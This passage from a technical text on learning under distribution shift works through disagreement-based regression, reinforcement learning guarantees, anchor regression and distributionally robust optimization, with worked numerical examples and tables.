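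| Candidate | Against the constant function | Against the uneven function | Worst comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −0.0092 | 0 |
| Uneven | 0.0092 | 0 | 0.0092 |

The rule picks the constant function, with a target error of 0.01 instead of 0.24. With 10,000 examples it does so reliably, because the gap of 0.0092 is about ten times its standard error. Least squares picks the uneven function more than half the time with the same number of examples.

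The rule also corrects the earlier linear example. The source-only line, 0.05x, is off by 0.3 at the outer inputs, −4 and 4, which make up 4% of the source and all of the target. The rival line, −0.025x, is exactly right at those inputs. The two lines differ by 0.3 at the outer inputs but by only 0.075 at the inner ones, −1 and 1, so the rule counts only the outer inputs. Weighted by the outer inputs' share of the source, the source-only line's squared error is 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0036 and the rival's is zero, so the rule chooses the rival.

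Among lines through the origin, the rule could return any slope between −0.0625 and 0.0125, since each has a worst comparison of zero. Their target errors are at most 0.0225, a quarter of the source-only line's target error of 0.09.

### Why the rule works

The proof has three steps. Write D(f, g) for the expected value of D̂(f, g).

1. **Non-negativity.** After averaging over the scatter in the outputs, the difference in loss at an input is (f(x) − μ(x))² − (g(x) − μ(x))². If the rival is f̄, then at every input that counts this is at least (τ − ε)² − ε² = τ² − 2τε, which is never negative when τ ≥ 2ε. So D(f, f̄) ≥ 0 for every f. Swapping the two functions reverses the sign, so D(f̄, g) ≤ 0 for every rival g. With unlimited data, no rival beats f̄.

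2. **Concentration.** The sample comparisons with f̄ must be close to their expected values. When τ ≥ 3ε, the variance of each term in the comparison is at most 12 times its mean. Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter bounds for averages with small variance, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f,

   D(f, f̄) ≤ 2D̂(f, f̄) + s, where s = 80 log(|F|/δ)/(3n)

Here |F| is the number of functions in the class. The error s falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n because the variance shrinks along with the mean.

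3. **Comparison.** The learner chose f̂ because its worst comparison is no worse than that of f̄. Combining this with the first two steps gives

   D(f̂, f̄) ≤ 2 max over g of D̂(f̂, g) + s ≤ 2 max over g of D̂(f̄, g) + s ≤ max over g of D(f̄, g) + 2s ≤ 2s

Wherever f̂ is off by at least τ + ε, it differs from f̄ by at least τ, so that input counts in the comparison. The result therefore limits the large errors of f̂. With τ = 3ε,

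E_S[ (f̂(x) − μ(x))² − ε², counted only where |f̂(x) − μ(x)| ≥ 4ε ] ≤ 160 log(2|F|/δ)/(3n)

The share of source inputs where f̂ is off by 4ε or more therefore shrinks to zero as n grows. Least squares does not guarantee this when the model is wrong, as the two-function construction shows.

### The guarantee and its constant

To bound the target error, split the target inputs by the size of the error. Inputs where f̂ is off by less than 4ε contribute at most 16ε². At the others, write the squared error as ε² plus the excess over ε². The ε² part contributes at most ε². The excess is never negative, so its target average is at most C times its source average, which the previous bound controls. Adding these up gives

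target error ≤ 17ε² + C · 160 log(2|F|/δ)/(3n)

The density ratio now multiplies only the statistical term, which vanishes as the sample grows. With two functions, C = 25, ε = 0.1, 95% confidence and a million examples, the bound is about 0.18, while the earlier finite-sample bound on least squares is 0.75. If the model is correct and τ shrinks as 1/√n, the rule has the same 1/n rate as least squares.

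The constant 17 can be reduced to 16, because the 16ε² and the ε² apply to different inputs, and weighting each by the share of inputs it covers gives at most 16ε². Amortila and colleagues reduce the constant to 10 by setting τ = 2ε, but the statistical term is then of order C√(log|F|/n), which falls much more slowly as n grows. They do not know the best possible constant, or whether a smaller constant requires a slower rate.

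With unlimited data, source-only training has a target error of at most Cε², so the new guarantee of 17ε² improves on that ceiling only if C exceeds 17. In the two-function example, the new ceiling is 0.17 and the source-only ceiling is 0.25. For linear models, C may need to be much larger than 17, because source-only training also has the bound ε²(1 + √λ)², which stays below 17ε² until λ reaches about 9.8. When the model is a line and the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the earlier limit of 3ε on the error at each input gives a lower ceiling of 9ε².

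### What the rule still lacks

The learner must choose τ, but ε is usually unknown. A larger τ is safe but weakens the guarantee. Amortila and colleagues propose trying thresholds that double each time. For each threshold, the learner keeps the functions whose worst comparison is small enough. It then selects the smallest threshold such that at least one function remains at that threshold and at every larger one. With high probability, f̄ remains at every threshold above 3ε, so the selected threshold is less than 6ε. The bound may rise from 17ε² to as much as 50ε², but it still does not depend on C.

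Computation is a harder problem. Each input counts fully or not at all, so the objective isn't convex and jumps as the candidate changes. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear computationally tractable. Comparing every pair of functions works only for small classes, and a linear model with ten weights and 100 possible values for each has 10²⁰ candidates. The statistical term depends only on the natural logarithm of that number, about 46, so the learner could have plenty of data and still be unable to find the answer.

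The theorem also covers only finite classes with bounded outputs and predictions. Amortila and colleagues expect they can relax both conditions, and the non-negativity step holds for any class. They report no experiments, so the evidence for the rule is entirely theoretical.

Later work does not appear to have removed these limits. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* covers infinite kernel classes, but its method weights the data by the density ratio, which requires information about the target. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) covers a related problem in models that generate a sequence of H tokens one at a time, as language models do. The error is the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution of sequences and the true one. If the best model in the class has an error of ε², ordinary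 next-token training can return one with an error of order ε²H, even with unlimited data.

A min-max method called the ρ-estimator keeps the error within a constant multiple of ε², but it is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues show that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can have an error of order ε²H. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant multiple of ε² for a simple linear version of these models. Avoiding amplification can therefore be computationally hard even when the data contain enough information. Whether an efficient version of disagreement-based regression exists remains open.

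### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the target depends on the learner's own decisions, so the targets are hard to list. A policy's actions affect which states come next, and a new policy may visit states that are rare in the training data.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of n past decisions, such as treatment records. It wants a policy with a high total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. One approach is to learn a function f(s, a) that gives the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The correct function satisfies Bellman's equation:

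f(s, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. An existing algorithm treats the quantity in brackets as the output of a regression and compares how well each candidate f and its rivals predict it. The only change Amortila and colleagues make is to count just the examples where f and the rival differ by at least τ.

They assume that some function in the class satisfies Bellman's equation to within ε, and that for every f the class contains a function within ε of the right-hand side. They also assume that no policy the class can produce makes any pair of state and action more than C times as common as in the data. The learned policy's reward then falls short of the best policy's by at most order

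( ε + √(C log(|F|/δ)/n) ) / (1 − γ)

The existing algorithm's guarantee has ε√C where the new rule's has ε. The factor is √C because the shortfall is not squared. With C = 100, the part of the guarantee that more data cannot reduce is about ten times smaller with the new rule, ignoring constants.

In online reinforcement learning, the agent collects its own data over T episodes of H steps each. Amortila and colleagues add the same filter to an algorithm called GOLF. The condition on C is now that some single distribution covers the states and actions of every policy to within a factor of C, though the agent does not need to know that distribution. The total shortfall over all episodes is then at most of order

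εHT + H√(C·T·log(TH|F|/δ)·log T)

The average shortfall per episode approaches order εH, again with no factor of C.

### When linear features make amplification unavoidable

These results may seem to conflict with several lower bounds. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent with d features whose linear combinations approximate the value of every policy. It shows that if the approximation error is of order √(H/d), the agent may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with H, even if it knows exactly how its actions change the state and only the rewards are unknown.

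Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain the core of the argument with a single decision among k actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. Each action has a feature vector of length 1, and the inner product of any two different vectors is at most ε in absolute value. If the weights equal the vector of the action with reward 1, the linear model predicts 1 for that action and a value within ε of 0 for every other, so its uniform error is at most ε.

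But the same feature vectors work whichever action wins, so they contain no information about which one it is. The agent can only try actions one by one, which takes (k + 1)/2 attempts on average. Such vectors exist whenever d is at least 8 ln(k)/ε². With a million actions and ε = 0.1, about 11,000 features are enough, and the agent still needs about half a million attempts.

Van Roy and Dong show that the size of ε√d separates the hard cases from the easy ones. If ε√d is large, features chosen without knowledge of the rewards can reach an error of ε, so a small error doesn't mean the features are useful. If ε√d is small enough, the features must be informative, and the agent can find a good action in a number of trials roughly proportional to d. Lattimore and colleagues extend this positive result to reinforcement learning with a simulator. Their method finds a policy within order ε√d/(1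 − γ)² of the best one, and the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states.

The lower bounds assume a weaker form of coverage than the guarantees for disagreement-based regression, so the two do not contradict each other. For linear features, the weaker form bounds λ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T, but not the density ratio. For example, suppose every source input is −1 or 1, the true output at both is 0, and the only target input is 10. The model is a line through the origin, and ε is 0.1. The lines 0.1x and −0.1x both fit the source to within ε, so the true output at 10 could be anything from −1.1 to 1.1, and no learner can guarantee an error below 1.1 there.

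In this example λ is 100, so 1.1 equals ε(1 + √λ), the bound for source-only training. Least squares is then the best possible rule in the worst case, and disagreement-based regression has no guarantee because C is infinite. Amortila and colleagues conclude that amplification by a factor of order √λ can be avoided if C is bounded, but not if only λ is bounded. For online learning, they limit this conclusion to methods that do not need more data as the number of states grows, because with enough data an agent could estimate the value of every state separately and have no model error.

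Some further assumptions make learning with linear features possible again. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that an agent can learn efficiently when the model's error under each policy is at most a constant ρ times that policy's shortfall from the best one. The model can then be wrong about bad policies but must be exact for the best. Researchers still don't fully understand how a wrong model and poor coverage combine in offline reinforcement learning when the errors have no such pattern, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the hardest open problems in the field.

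## Linear guarantees from several training environments

Disagreement-based regression protects against shifts in the inputs, but only if the relation between inputs and output stays the same. A learner with data from several hospitals can relax that assumption if each record is labeled with its hospital, or environment. The learner can then measure how the training hospitals differ and guard against larger differences of the same kind. These can include differences in a hidden cause, which change the relation between inputs and output.

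### A hidden cause

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example that we can put in hospital terms. Let x be a patient's dose of sedative and y the length of stay. Severity of illness, h, raises both, but nobody records it:

x = a + h + scatter

y = x + 2h + scatter

All quantities are measured as differences from their averages. Severity and the two scatter terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The hospital's dosing policy, a, is −1 at half the training hospitals and +1 at the rest.

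An extra unit of sedative lengthens the stay by one day. Patients on high doses also tend to be sicker, so the average stay at dose x is 2x − a. This relation differs between hospitals, as in the earlier example with emergency admissions, because a patient on a given dose at a hospital that uses sedatives sparingly is probably sicker than a patient on the same dose elsewhere.

### Anchor regression

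For a line with weights β, let m_e(β) be the average residual in environment e and s_e²(β) the variance of the residuals around that average. The risk in that environment is m_e² + s_e². Anchor regression penalizes the first part by a factor γ:

minimize Σ w_e s_e²(β) + γ Σ w_e m_e(β)²

Here w_e is the environment's share of the training data. At γ = 1 the objective is the ordinary average risk, so the solution is least squares. A larger γ brings each hospital's average residual closer to zero but increases the variance of the residuals within hospitals. To compute the solution, the learner multiplies each environment's average inputs and output by √γ, leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs least squares on the result.

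In the sedative example, the average residual is (1 − β)a and the variance is (3 − β)² + (1 − β)² + 1. The best slope is therefore 1 + 2/(2 + γ). The table gives the risk at a new hospital with dosing policy t.

| Method | γ | Slope | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 | Risk at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove hospital averages | 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 19.0 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
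| Anchor regression | 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Instrumental variables | ∞ | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The estimator in the last row uses only the differences between hospitals and recovers the causal effect of the drug, one day per unit. Its risk doesn't depend on the dosing policy, but is higher than the risk of least squares unless t is about 2 or more. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has a lower risk than the causal slope until t reaches about 3.5.

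The guarantee in Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues explains the choice of γ. Suppose that the variables follow a linear system and that each environment adds a fixed shift δ_e to it. A new environment adds a shift v. The residual of any linear predictor is then a noise term plus r·v, where the vector r depends on β. The noise has the same variance everywhere in the simplest case, so only (r·v)² changes with the shift. Now let v range over all shifts with

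(u·v)² ≤ γ Σ w_e (u·δ_e)² for every direction u

These shifts form an ellipsoid whose limit in each direction is √γ times the root mean square of the training shifts in that direction. The largest value of (r·v)² in the ellipsoid is γ Σ w_e m_e(β)², so the worst-case risk equals the anchor objective. In the example, setting γ = 5 gives the best protection against policies up to √5 (about 2.24). Least squares gives the same guarantee for policies up to 1, the size of the training shifts.

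The environments may also affect the hidden cause or the outcome directly. For example, if better nursing shortens stays at some hospitals, instrumental variables no longer give the causal effect. The guarantee still holds because the shift v can act on any of the variables. Londschien, Burger and colleagues used anchor regression in their intensive care study.

The path of solutions is also a diagnostic, somewhat like White's reweighting test. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that, under their model's conditions, if anchor regression and least squares give the same weights, then no hidden cause confounds the relation and the weights have a causal meaning. In the sedative example, the slope falls from 2 to 1 along the path.

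### Rare shifts

Anchor regression measures the training shifts by an average, so a large but rare shift has little influence on the ellipsoid. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, replaces that average with the average over the worst share α of the training data:

minimize Σ w_e s_e²(β) + γ · CVaR_α(m_e(β)²)

At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. As α falls, the set of shifts grows from the ellipsoid toward the smallest convex set that contains the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. The objective again equals the worst-case risk over the set, and it is convex for a linear model.

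Londschien's example has two inputs, each the sum of a shift, a hidden cause and scatter. The output is the sum of the two hidden causes and noise. In 90% of the training data, the two shifts are (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the noise has variance 2. In the remaining 10%, they are (0, 3) or (0, −3), and the noise has variance 1.

The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 in the second. The ellipsoid is therefore a circle of radius √(0.9γ), and it includes the rare shifts only when γ is at least 10. At that size it also includes shifts of 3 in the first direction, where the training shifts never exceeded 1. With α = 0.1, the rare environments can make up the whole tail. The set at γ = 1 is then a diamond with corners at the four training shifts, and it includes no shift larger than 1 in the first direction.

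The table below shows the fits with unlimited data. Its last column gives the largest risk over the diamond when the noise has its average variance of 1.9.

| Method | Weights | Risk, common shifts | Risk, rare shifts | Worst risk over the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 | 4.07 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 | 3.64 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 | 3.35 |
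| Smallest worst-group risk | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 4.11 |

The tail average does better than the large γ in both kinds of environment. Minimizing the worst-group risk gives nearly the same line as least squares, because the extra noise in the common environments makes their risk about as high as that of the rare ones. That line has the smallest maximum risk over the two existing groups, but CVaR anchor regression is the better choice if a future environment could combine a rare shift with ordinary noise.

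The advantage depends on how the shifts are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, lowering α to 0.1 has the same effect on the ideal solution as multiplying γ by about 4.4, but it makes the estimate from a finite sample more variable. In simulations with three other designs, including the one above, Londschien found that a smaller α lowered both the median risk and its 90th percentile with at least 1,000 examples.

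Londschien also tried the method on New York taxi fares. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The models predicted the logarithm of the total charge from distance, duration, time of day and a few other inputs. The test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the pandemic. Among settings with about the same average test risk, lowering α and γ together reduced the average risk over the worst tenth of zones for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network. The proof covers only the linear model, and Londschien matched the settings using April fares, which a developer choosing α and γ in July would not have had.

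### Keeping what the environments share

In 2015 Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed maximin effects, which maximize the smallest variance that the model explains in any environment. With outcomes centered at zero, the variance explained is

E_e[y²] − E_e[(y − f(x))²]

Predicting zero everywhere scores zero, so the maximin predictor's worst score is never negative, and it does at least as well as that baseline in every training environment. Each environment has its own best weights, and Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, describe the maximin weights as the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of those best weights. The method therefore tends to drop an input whose effect has opposite signs in different environments, as albumin's did in Boston and Dresden.

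For two hospitals and a single input of variance 1, the slopes differ by criterion as follows.

| Slopes at the two hospitals | Worst risk, equal noise | Worst risk, second hospital noisier by 4 | Worst regret | Worst explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The extra noise does not affect regret or explained variance. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives the midpoint, while maximizing the worst-case explained variance gives the smallest effect that every hospital supports, which can be needlessly cautious if the target resembles the second hospital.

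Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend maximin effects beyond linear models, for a learner that also has a sample of target inputs. They assume that the target's distribution of outcomes given the inputs is some mixture of those at the L source hospitals. Let f_l be the true regression function at hospital l. Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the best predictor is Σ q_l f_l(x), where the weights q_l are nonnegative, add up to 1 and minimize

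E_T[(Σ q_l f_l(x))²]

Each hospital can fit its own model by any method, and the learner then only has to solve a small quadratic problem for the weights. If experts know roughly what mixture to expect, the learner can restrict the weights to a convex set around it. Wang and colleagues show that the regret version of this problem is NP-hard for general convex sets, while their own version remains easy to solve. Their theorem assumes that the model class contains every f_l, so the formula does not apply if the true functions are curved and the class contains only lines.

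A weighted average of the hospitals' models can also be wrong when the inputs are distributed differently at each hospital and the learner has no target inputs. Freni and colleagues instead fit one model to minimize the largest risk, regret or loss of explained variance over the training environments. Their model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts one value per region. The simplest version keeps the regions of an ordinary forest and chooses new values to perform as well as possible in the worst environment.

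The guarantee for explained variance, like those for risk and regret, extends to every mixture of the training distributions. It does not extend to shifts larger than any in training, which anchor regression covers. In a simulation with three environments that differed in both the inputs and their relation to the output, the maximum-risk forest had a mean integrated squared error of 2.25, compared with 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 4.48 for a maximin-style average of separate forests.

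### Adjusting each environment first

*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) treats each environment as a different linear distortion of the same underlying features. The method rescales and rotates each environment's inputs so that the input variables are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then fits one linear predictor to the adjusted data. For regression, it also constrains the average prediction in each environment to be zero, so a new environment's unknown average should have little effect on the predictions. Without data from the target environment, the method adjusts new inputs by the average of the training adjustments.

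The resulting predictor is minimax over targets that can change without limit in directions where the training environments differ, but only slightly in new directions. This guarantee assumes that the relation between the underlying features and the output is the same everywhere, and that the guessed adjustment is close to the target's own. Rosenfeld and colleagues also bound how fast the risk approaches the minimax value as the number of environments grows. Earlier analyses established only a number of environments beyond which a method succeeds.

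The linear setting is less restrictive if a neural network supplies the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues took normally trained image classifiers and retrained only the last linear layer, using extra data from the target domain. Accuracy was roughly 10–15% higher than with the best existing methods, which had no target data. So the features were good enough for the target domain, and most of the lost accuracy came from the linear predictor.

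### Shifts unlike those in training

The guarantees above depend on the training environments differing from each other in the same way that the new environment differs from them. Suppose the new hospital in the sedative example has an ordinary dosing policy, but its patients are one unit sicker. The average residual is then 3 − β, so a smaller slope does more harm. The risk is 5.0 for least squares, 7.0 for anchor regression with γ = 5, and 9.0 for the causal slope. If the training hospitals had differed in severity instead of dosing policy, anchor regression with the same γ would have raised the slope to 2.71 and lowered the risk to 4.1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give an example with a shifted hidden cause, in which the causal slope does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

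What is the best any method can do when the inputs shift in a direction that never varied between the training environments? Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, answer this for linear models with hidden causes. Differences between environments reveal the causal weights only in the directions where those environments differ. In any other direction, many causal weights fit the training data equally well, and each implies a different risk after a shift. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over the shifts and over all causal weights that fit the data:

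worst-case risk = (worst-case risk from familiar shifts) + g · (L + ‖β_new‖)²

Here g is the squared strength of the new shifts, β_new is the part of the predictor's weights along the new directions, and L is the largest possible size of the causal effect that the training data leave undetermined. The learner must assume that L is finite, since otherwise the worst-case risk is infinite.

Any weight along a new direction increases the second term. When g is large enough, the best choice is β_new = 0, so the predictor ignores those directions. When g is small, it gives them some weight because they help predict outcomes in an unshifted environment. Even the best predictor's risk grows in proportion to g.

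To see this in the sedative example, suppose every training hospital had the same policy, a = 0, and the learner knows only that a unit of sedative changes the stay by at most 4 days in either direction. For a new policy t, the worst-case risk of a nonnegative slope β is

t²(4 + β)² + 3 + 2(2 − β)²

The best slope is 2 at t = 0, about 1.33 at t = 0.5, and 0 from t = 1 onward. At t = 1, ignoring the dose (a slope of 0) gives a worst-case risk of 27, compared with 39 for the least-squares slope of 2. But under the true effect of 1, ignoring the dose has a risk of 12, compared with 4 for least squares. A tighter limit on the effect makes the method less cautious. If the learner knew the effect was at most 1.5 days, the best slope would not reach 0 until t = 1.63.

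Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on measurements of gene activity in single cells, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been switched off. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression was among the best methods. Once some test cells had a different predictor gene switched off, anchor regression did worse than least squares, and the predictor designed for unseen directions did better than both. The gap grew with the share of such cells. Real gene activity may not follow the linear model, so this is some evidence that the approach works even when the theory's assumptions don't hold.

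### Curved relations and too few environments

The theorem for anchor regression allows for a hidden cause but assumes a linear relation. In Londschien's simulation, the true function is 0.1x³ and the average input in an environment lies between 0 and 4. At the upper end of that range, least squares had a risk of 17.65. Anchor regression with γ = 16 increased the risk to 18.79, and CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 lowered it only to 16.63.

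The penalty does so little because it applies only to the average residual, while about four fifths of the risk at the upper end is variance within the environment, mostly because the line is too flat for the curve there. Anchor methods are therefore a poor remedy for a wrong function class. Minimizing the average total risk over the worst tenth of environments lowered the risk at the upper end to 11.50, but raised it at the lower end from 5.84 to 8.67.

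The number of environments limits what the learner can find out about possible shifts. The averages of K environments can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions. If the nine intensive care databases were the only environments, their averages would differ in at most eight directions, fewer than the number of inputs in a model with a few dozen measurements. The result of Kostin and colleagues would apply to any other direction of shift, unless the learner could detect it from differences in the spread of the inputs.

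Each environment also needs enough data. Londschien points out that the squared average residual, estimated from n_e patients, is too high by s_e²/n_e on average. A small hospital with noisy outcomes can therefore appear to have a large shift, and the tail average may then include it. Subtracting an estimate of this bias helps but makes the objective nonconvex. Without the correction, the bias effectively caps γ at the number of patients per hospital when hospitals are of equal size.

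## What the guarantee costs in average performance

Least squares finds the line with the smallest average error on the source. How much average performance a robust method gives up depends on how far it moves from that line toward the minimax line.

### The price of each step

Suppose again that the output is exactly x², the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the target may be any distribution on that interval. Source-only training gives x − 1/6, and minimax risk gives x − 1/8. Between them are the lines x − c, with c from 1/6 down to 1/8. The gap between the curve and one of these lines, x² − x + c, has a mean of c − 1/6 and a variance of 1/180 over the source. Its largest value is c, at the two ends of the interval. Hence

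average error = 1/180 + (1/6 − c)² and worst error = c²

| c | Average error | Change | Worst error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1667 (source-only) | 0.00556 | | 0.0278 | |
| 0.1567 | 0.00566 | +1.8% | 0.0245 | −11.6% |
| 0.1467 | 0.00596 | +7.2% | 0.0215 | −22.6% |
| 0.1367 | 0.00646 | +16.2% | 0.0187 | −32.8% |
| 0.1250 (minimax) | 0.00729 | +31% | 0.0156 | −44% |

No other line improves on these in one column without doing worse in the other. If a line has a slope other than 1, reflecting its gaps from the curve about x = 1/2 gives the gaps of a second line with the same average and worst errors. The average of the two lines has a slope of 1, and neither of its errors is larger.

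The first step of 0.01 lowers the worst error by 32 times as much as it raises the average error. For the last 0.01 before c = 1/8, the ratio is only 3.5. The ratio starts high because the average error is flat at its minimum, so moving a small distance t from the source-only line raises the average error by t² but lowers the worst error by about t/3. The same reasoning applies to other smooth losses, since the average risk has zero slope at the source-only fit and the worst-case risk usually does not.

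A learner can also choose c by giving the worst error weight s and the average error weight 1 − s. The best c is then (1 − s)/6, which falls as s grows until it reaches 1/8. Setting s to 5% lowers the worst error by almost 10% and raises the average error by 1.25%. At 25%, the best line is the minimax line.

Limiting the density ratio also limits the increase in average error. The robust line for C = 10 lowers the worst-case error by about 30%, but its average error is about 17% above the minimum. For C = 2, the average error rises by only 0.5%, but the worst-case error barely improves.

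### When there is nothing to trade

The trade-off vanishes when the same line is best for both average and worst-case performance. This happens if the linear model is correct and only the inputs shift, or if the source inputs already follow the distribution that the adversary would choose.

Restricting the learner's choices can have a similar effect. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that source-only training tends to generalize well and withstand moderate shifts in highly constrained problems. It also analyzes the case where the learner picks from a finite list of solutions. If the best solution beats the runner-up by a clear margin, a small shift changes their risks too little to reverse their order, so a robust method picks the same solution as source-only training.

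Duchi and Namkoong expect the guarantee to reduce average performance only slightly when very large losses are rare, because the worst cases are then not much worse than typical ones. Heavy-tailed losses make robustness more valuable, but they also make it harder to learn from a finite sample.

### The cost in data

The calculations so far assume unlimited source data. With n examples, the learner must also estimate the worst-case risk, which depends on the rarest cases in the sample. For example, if the density ratio is capped at C = 10, the adversary puts all its weight on the worst tenth of the examples, so only about 100 of 1,000 contribute to the estimate.

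For f-divergence balls, the cost depends on the power k, where a smaller k lets the adversary make rare cases much more common. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for bounded losses, the fitted model's worst-case risk exceeds the smallest possible value by at most order

n^(−1/max(q, 2)), where q = k/(k − 1)

up to a logarithmic factor. If k = 1.5, then q = 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the rate is n^(−1/3).

| k | q | Rate | Extra data needed to cut the bound to a tenth |
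|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |

The rates are slow because a rare, large loss can add substantially to the worst-case risk and still be missing from the sample. Suppose a predictor has a loss of M in one case out of 1,000 and no loss otherwise, so its average loss is 0.001M. With k = 1.5 and a radius of ρ = 1, the adversary can make that case about 92 times as common, which raises the risk to about 0.092M. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing the rare case, and the learner would then estimate the worst-case risk as zero. In general, a loss that occurs once in n cases adds a term of order n^(−1/q) to the worst-case risk, but a sample of n cases often fails to include it.

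Duchi and Namkoong also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can converge faster on every problem, but many individual problems are easier. If the worst-case risk is smooth enough near its minimum, the fitted weights approach their limit at the usual 1/√n rate, and the learner can compute confidence intervals for them.

### Paying for shifts that never happen

Critics often call DRO too pessimistic because it gives up average performance to guard against targets that may never occur. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raise a different objection by showing that f-divergence DRO can fail to provide any robustness in classification.

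Their first theorem concerns the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The adversary can do nothing better than raise the weight of the misclassified cases, and the effect depends only on how many of them there are. In a k = 2 ball of radius 0.02, the worst-case error rate for a classifier with error rate e is

e + 0.2 · √(e(1 − e))

A source error rate of 10% becomes 16% in the worst case, and 20% becomes 28%. The classifier with the lower source error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless the ball is so large that both worst-case rates are 100%. Minimizing the worst-case error rate therefore gives the same classifier as minimizing the source error rate. Two classifiers with the same source error rate have the same worst-case error rate, even if one's mistakes all affect one small group of patients and the other's are spread evenly.

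In practice, learners train with a smoother substitute, such as logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that if the class contains every possible function, DRO with a common substitute loss still leads to the best classifier for the source. For restricted classes, including linear models and neural networks with one output, they prove only that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. At a stationary point, small changes to the model give no first-order improvement. When the linear model is wrong, DRO and ordinary training can therefore give different classifiers, but the steeper loss mainly makes the fit more sensitive to outliers.

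The objection is much weaker for regression, where training and evaluation use the same squared loss. A steeper loss can then lower the worst-case risk used for evaluation, as the x² example shows. Hu and colleagues still warn that outliers can dominate such a fit.

Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. The developer sorts the training data into groups, and the adversary can change how common each group is but not the mix of cases within it. Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear classifiers, grouping the data either by class or by subcategory within each class. The table gives error rates in percent for source-only training, DRO without groups and DRO with groups.

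| Data | Ordinary error | Worst-case error over group shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by class | 15.3, 15.4, 18.7 | 30.4, 30.4, 19.1 |
| Letters, by class | 14.3, 15.2, 19.3 | 36.6, 34.7, 22.5 |
| Newsgroups, by subcategory | 19.0, 20.6, 23.3 | 35.6, 37.8, 31.1 |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2, 30.8, 32.2 | 39.5, 47.9, 39.6 |

DRO without groups had a higher worst-case error than source-only training in 9 of the 12 comparisons, while DRO with groups had a lower worst-case error in 11 of the 12. The exception was the satellite data with shifts between classes, where the ordinary error rose by 7 points and the worst-case error did not improve.

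### Choosing the set

For groups and a small χ²-type ball, Hu and colleagues write the worst-case risk as

average risk + √δ · (standard deviation of the risk across groups)

The average risk weights each source group in proportion to its size, and δ is the radius. A developer can estimate the average risk and the differences between groups by cross-validation, then increase δ until the smaller differences no longer justify the higher average risk. The developer therefore decides how much average performance to give up instead of guessing the future shift.

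Duchi and Namkoong suggest tuning on a small extra sample from a group that is harder than average. In their simulation, the weights of the true linear function varied with a hidden variable G between 0 and 1, and low values of G were less common. They trained on 1,000 examples and used another 100 with G = 0.5 to choose the uncertainty set. The model also did well at the extreme G = 0, with little loss in average performance. But this was an easy case for the method, because the weights changed smoothly between G = 0.5 and G = 0.

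A small weight on the robust part of the objective may work best. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) varied this weight, α. Performance on the worst group improved at first and then leveled off at modest values of α, while the overall mean squared error stayed fairly stable. The main experiments use α = 0.05, which leaves most of the weight on average accuracy. This pattern resembles the x² example, where the first steps toward robustness reduced average performance only slightly, although the paper's models are far more flexible than a line.

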